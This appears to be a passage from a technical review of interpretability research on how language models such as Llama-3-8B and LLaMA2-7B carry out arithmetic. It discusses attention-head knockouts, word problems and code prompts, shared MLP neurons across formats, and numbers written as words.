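For models that split numbers into digits, the closest evidence on longer numbers comes from Yu and Ananiadou's knockouts in Llama-7B. Within each operation, the same head mattered most for one-, two- and three-digit operands. Removing L17H22 lowered subtraction accuracy by 62.2% with one digit, 52.6% with two and 56.9% with three. Removing L14H19 lowered division accuracy by 54.9%, 71.8% and 53.2%. Removing L20H18, the strongest head for multiplication, never lowered accuracy by more than 11.2%. As with addition, these heads could still be moving one digit at a time.

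Mamidanna and colleagues did not study Qwen or Gemma because their averaging method assumes that one token holds the whole number. If "226" is split into digits, the averaging would preserve the final 6 but erase the 22 before it. If the model gathers the number at its last digit in early layers, accuracy would then collapse. The method can treat neighbouring tokens as one group, but only when the last token determines the others, which a final 6 does not. Averaging over prompts that share the complete operand would preserve all its digits and still remove information about the other operand.

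Nikankin and colleagues give a broader reason their results might not generalize. People add and subtract digit by digit on paper, so a model that receives separate digits might learn a different procedure from the pattern matching that neurons perform in Llama 3. Baeumel and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 9B don't settle this, because the model only had to predict the first digit of the answer.

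Work on newer model families has mostly tested units larger than an attention head. In OLMo 2 7B, which reads each three-digit number as one token, Baeumel and colleagues swapped entire attention layers and found that the transfer begins in layer 17, slightly later than in Llama-3-8B. Merin replaced the whole vector at a token in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither study separates the heads within a layer, so neither can show whether these models have counterparts of L15H13 and L16H21.

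## Word problems, code and other phrasings

Most searches for individual heads used formulas such as "226 - 68 =". A model may also receive the same subtraction as a question, a story or a line of Python, where the numbers appear among other words and there may be no operator symbol. In LLaMA2-7B, the heads that matter for simple calculations also matter for word problems. In Llama-3-8B, however, two layers are enough to bring the operands to the last token of a formula, but those layers fail almost completely on stories and code.

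### Removing the key heads on word problems

Zhang and colleagues took the ten heads that had most affected LLaMA2-7B's calculations when patched, replaced their outputs with averages, and tested the model on SVAMP, a set of short school word problems. Accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8%, a relative loss of 66%, close to the 69% loss on sentences the researchers had generated themselves. In one SVAMP problem, a boy has 12 bottle caps and finds 53 more. The intact model begins its answer with 6, the first digit of 65, but after the replacement it begins with 5.

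The search for the heads already included stories, so this is a smaller jump from formulas to stories than it appears. Four of the addition templates are about people who collect objects, such as "Mary has 3 apples, then Mary gains 4 apples", and eight are about spans of time, such as a war that lasts five years.

The researchers also repeated the search on GSM8K, whose problems are longer. They built the counterfactuals by changing what the problem asks for, for instance by replacing "Calculate the number" of free gigabytes on a USB drive with "Describe the location". Six of the ten strongest heads were the same as before, including the operand heads L12H22 and L13H11 and the operator head L11H8, which attends to the "%" sign in this problem. Removing only these six heads reduced accuracy by 56% on the generated sentences and by 52% on GSM8K. Removing the four heads that appear only in the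 GSM8K search reduced accuracy by 2% on the generated sentences and by 26% on GSM8K. These losses must be relative, since LLaMA2-7B gets only 14.6% of GSM8K right before any heads are removed.

The four additional heads attend mostly to text. L19H6 attends to "GB" and L29H5 to a full stop, which Zhang and colleagues connect with reading comprehension. Attention to a full stop is weak evidence for that, because heads often attend to tokens that carry little information, as Llama's heads do with the start marker. The knockouts are better evidence. Removing all ten GSM8K heads caused a 65% loss, less than the 78% total from removing the two groups separately. Some problems therefore probably fail when either group is missing, as expected if word problems need both. GSM8K problems also take several calculations, so if the model wrote out its working, a missing head could have caused an error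 at any step.

### The two-layer window outside formulas

Mamidanna and colleagues tested their reduced version of Llama-3-8B on five other ways of writing a sum or a difference. In this version, the last token reads the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16. The operands are still digits, and faithfulness is again the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced version keeps.

| Prompt for addition | Full model's accuracy (A + B, A − B) | Faithfulness, A + B | Faithfulness, A − B |
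|---|---|---|---|
| A + B = | 0.962, 0.899 | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| The sum of A and B is | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| What is the sum of A and B? Answer: | 0.999, 0.991 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| If you add A to B, you will get | 0.999, 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have | 0.998, 0.994 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| a = A; b = B; print(a + b) # should print | 0.999, 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

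In the statements, questions and instructions, the two layers work at least as well as in addition formulas. The equals sign is therefore not essential, and the words between the operands and the last token don't hurt performance. The lowest score in this group, 0.905, is for the oddly worded prompt "If you subtract A to B", though the full model always computes A − B for it.

The reduced model fails on nearly every story and program, although the full model solves more than 99% of them. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that these prompts require other components to supply an understanding of meaning. If they averaged the stories in the same way as the formulas, the averages preserve the fact that "Together" calls for addition and erase only the traces that a number leaves at other tokens, so the loss of those traces may explain the failures.

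The failure therefore suggests that, in stories and code, the model copies the numbers to other tokens before layer 15 and that the last token depends on these copies. For example, in the Python prompt "a = 42; b = 20; print(a + b)", the model can look up the value of the second "a" when it processes that token. The last token could then read 42 there instead of at "42", and averaging would replace the stored 42 with a blend of all possible values. In "The sum of 42 and 20 is", by contrast, only a few words that are the same in every prompt separate the two numbers from the last token.

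The problem may also be only the window, because the researchers chose layers 15 and 16 on sums of three numbers and kept them for every other prompt. In a story, the last token may have to read the operands a layer earlier or later, or the other tokens may have to keep reading each other after layer 14. Repeating the search on the cookie prompts would separate these cases. If faithfulness recovered only when the averaging stopped earlier, the model would need early copying. If it recovered when the last token could read for longer, the transfer would take more layers.

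Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, separated expressing the relationships in a problem from carrying out the calculation in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K and SVAMP, without written reasoning, calculation limited accuracy far more than expressing the relationships did. Patching experiments indicate that the models first form an abstract version of the problem and then compute the answer, in a single forward pass. The researchers could also transfer the abstract version from one prompt to another.

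This explains how a head can be necessary but not sufficient for solving a word problem. The model can't start the calculation unless some head brings 42 and 20 to the last token, so removing that head ruins the answer. But the head can only bring the right numbers if earlier layers have identified which numbers are operands and which operation to apply. A story may also include irrelevant numbers, such as the price of the cookies or Jane's age. Earlier layers have little to work out in a formula, because every number is an operand and the operator has its own token.

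The evidence for the two halves of this explanation comes from different models, LLaMA2-7B for the knockouts on word problems and Llama-3-8B for the two-layer test. Silencing L15H13 and L16H21 in Llama-3-8B on the cookie prompts would show whether the heads that carry operands in formulas are also necessary in stories.

### The same late neurons in formulas, stories and code

In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues asked whether the same MLP neurons produce the answer in every format. They studied the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They wrote each problem as a formula, as Python code and as a word problem, always with the answer as the next single token.

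Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B both multiply most accurately when the problem is written as code. Llama-3-8B solves 96.9% of multiplications written as code, 75.4% written as formulas and 65.3% written as word problems. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures are 73.3%, 21.0% and 48.2%. For the main experiments, the researchers kept only problems that the model answers correctly, 200 for each operation and format, and used half to find the neurons and half to test them.

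In Llama-3-8B, linear probes for the answer first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 for formulas, code and word problems alike. The layer was also the same across formats in Llama-3.2-3B (18) and Llama-3.2-1B (14). For each format, the researchers then ranked the last-token neurons from layer 16 on. The overlap between the three rankings (neurons on all three lists divided by neurons on at least one) was greatest when each list held 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and shrank as the lists grew. Random lists would overlap more as they grew, so the result suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons and that each also uses some of its own.

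Three interventions tested whether this core matters:

1. The researchers kept only the shared neurons and replaced all other MLP neurons from layer 16 on with their averages. Nearly all performance returned, more gradually for multiplication and division.
2. They averaged only the shared neurons. Performance fell quickly, while averaging an equal number of random neurons had little effect.
3. They took problems that the model solved in one format and missed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one.

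In the third experiment, copying about 50 neurons per layer from code or word problems into formulas corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90%, while the results of copying from code varied and got worse with larger sets of neurons. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

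Naganna and colleagues infer that a model fails in one format because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because it uses a different circuit. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't explain why the activations are wrong. Most of the shared neurons respond to the result. In the classification of Llama-3-8B's addition neurons on formulas, about 79% of the labels refer to the result (its range, remainder or digits) and the rest to the operands. Copying these activations from a successful run therefore supplies much of the finished answer. This could correct a failed run even if its own operands never properly reached the last token. To see how much of the answer the neurons carry, one could copy their activations from a problem with different operands and count how often the model gives that problem's answer.

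The classification also indicates that the shared neurons do similar work in each format. A neuron can have several labels, and for one operation, 53.9% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set in all three formats, compared with 5.2% with shuffled labels. For the other operations, 20% to 25% matched exactly. A looser measure, the overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats, averaged 0.75 across the four operations. The overlap of 0.76 for multiplication is weaker evidence, however, because many neurons have the same common labels, and shuffled labels gave an overlap of 0.57.

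These tests left all attention heads intact, so the model could still move information between tokens as a story required. The success of the shared neurons on stories is therefore compatible with the failure of the two-layer subgraph. Mamidanna and colleagues restricted the routes to the last token, while Naganna and colleagues restricted the calculation after the information had arrived.

Together, the two results place most of the difference between formats before the late MLPs. If the same neurons respond to 42 + 20 in a formula, a story and a program, the last token must hold the operands in a similar form each time. The probe results are consistent with this, since the answer becomes readable at layer 19 in every format. Some heads could move the operands to the last token in all three formats, and L15H13 and L16H21 are natural candidates. Naganna and colleagues leave this to future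 work. One test would be to copy the output of L16H21 from the story "John has 42 cookies. Jane has 20 cookies" into "30 + 20 =". If the head carries the first operand in the same form in both, the answer should change from 50 to 62.

### Numbers written as words

Writing the numbers as words changes the input more than rewording the text around them does. For small numbers, this seems to affect the mechanism only modestly, since Stolfo and colleagues found the same late MLP site in GPT-J with number words as with digits.

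Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extended the comparison to the connections between components in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each task, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection from one head or MLP to another affects the answer, and kept the connections with the highest estimates as the circuit. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, but the circuit was different when the model had to spell out the same expression in words instead of calculating it. The connections a model uses therefore depend more on whether it has to calculate than on how the input is written. Comparing connections is closer to studying routing than comparing neurons is, because some connections start or end at attention heads. But the overlap between whole circuits doesn't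 identify the heads that carry the operands.

Models have far more trouble with larger numbers written as words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 base models on the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The operands had two or three digits, and each prompt began with one solved example. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

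For each format, the researchers identified a circuit, the 1% of MLP units that most affected whether the model gave its answer to a problem such as "44 + 22" or its answer to "44 − 22". They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the method also works in formats where the model usually fails. The digit and English circuits shared about a quarter of their units. The Spanish and Italian circuits each shared about one unit in seven or eight with the digit circuit. Models with a larger overlap did better in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), but the trend for Italian was not significant.

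On individual word problems, the model also almost never succeeded when it made little use of the digit circuit. It was more likely to succeed when it used the circuit more, but it still often failed. In Llama-3.1-8B, use of the digit circuit explained about as much of the variation in English results as the model's uncertainty about its next token did (11.0% and 11.9%), but much less in Spanish (5.3% and 20.4%).

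These figures are compatible with Naganna and colleagues' finding of shared neurons because the two studies selected prompts differently. Naganna and colleagues looked for shared neurons only in problems the model solves, whereas de Varda and colleagues included the failures. When the model fails, the digit circuit may be only weakly active because the operands never arrived in a usable form. In "forty-four plus twenty-two", the model may first have to combine "forty" and "four" at one position before any head can copy 44 to the last token. Neither study tested this, since both examined MLP units. De Varda and colleagues' two prompts also contain the same operands, so a component that only transports the numbers would barely show up in their comparison.
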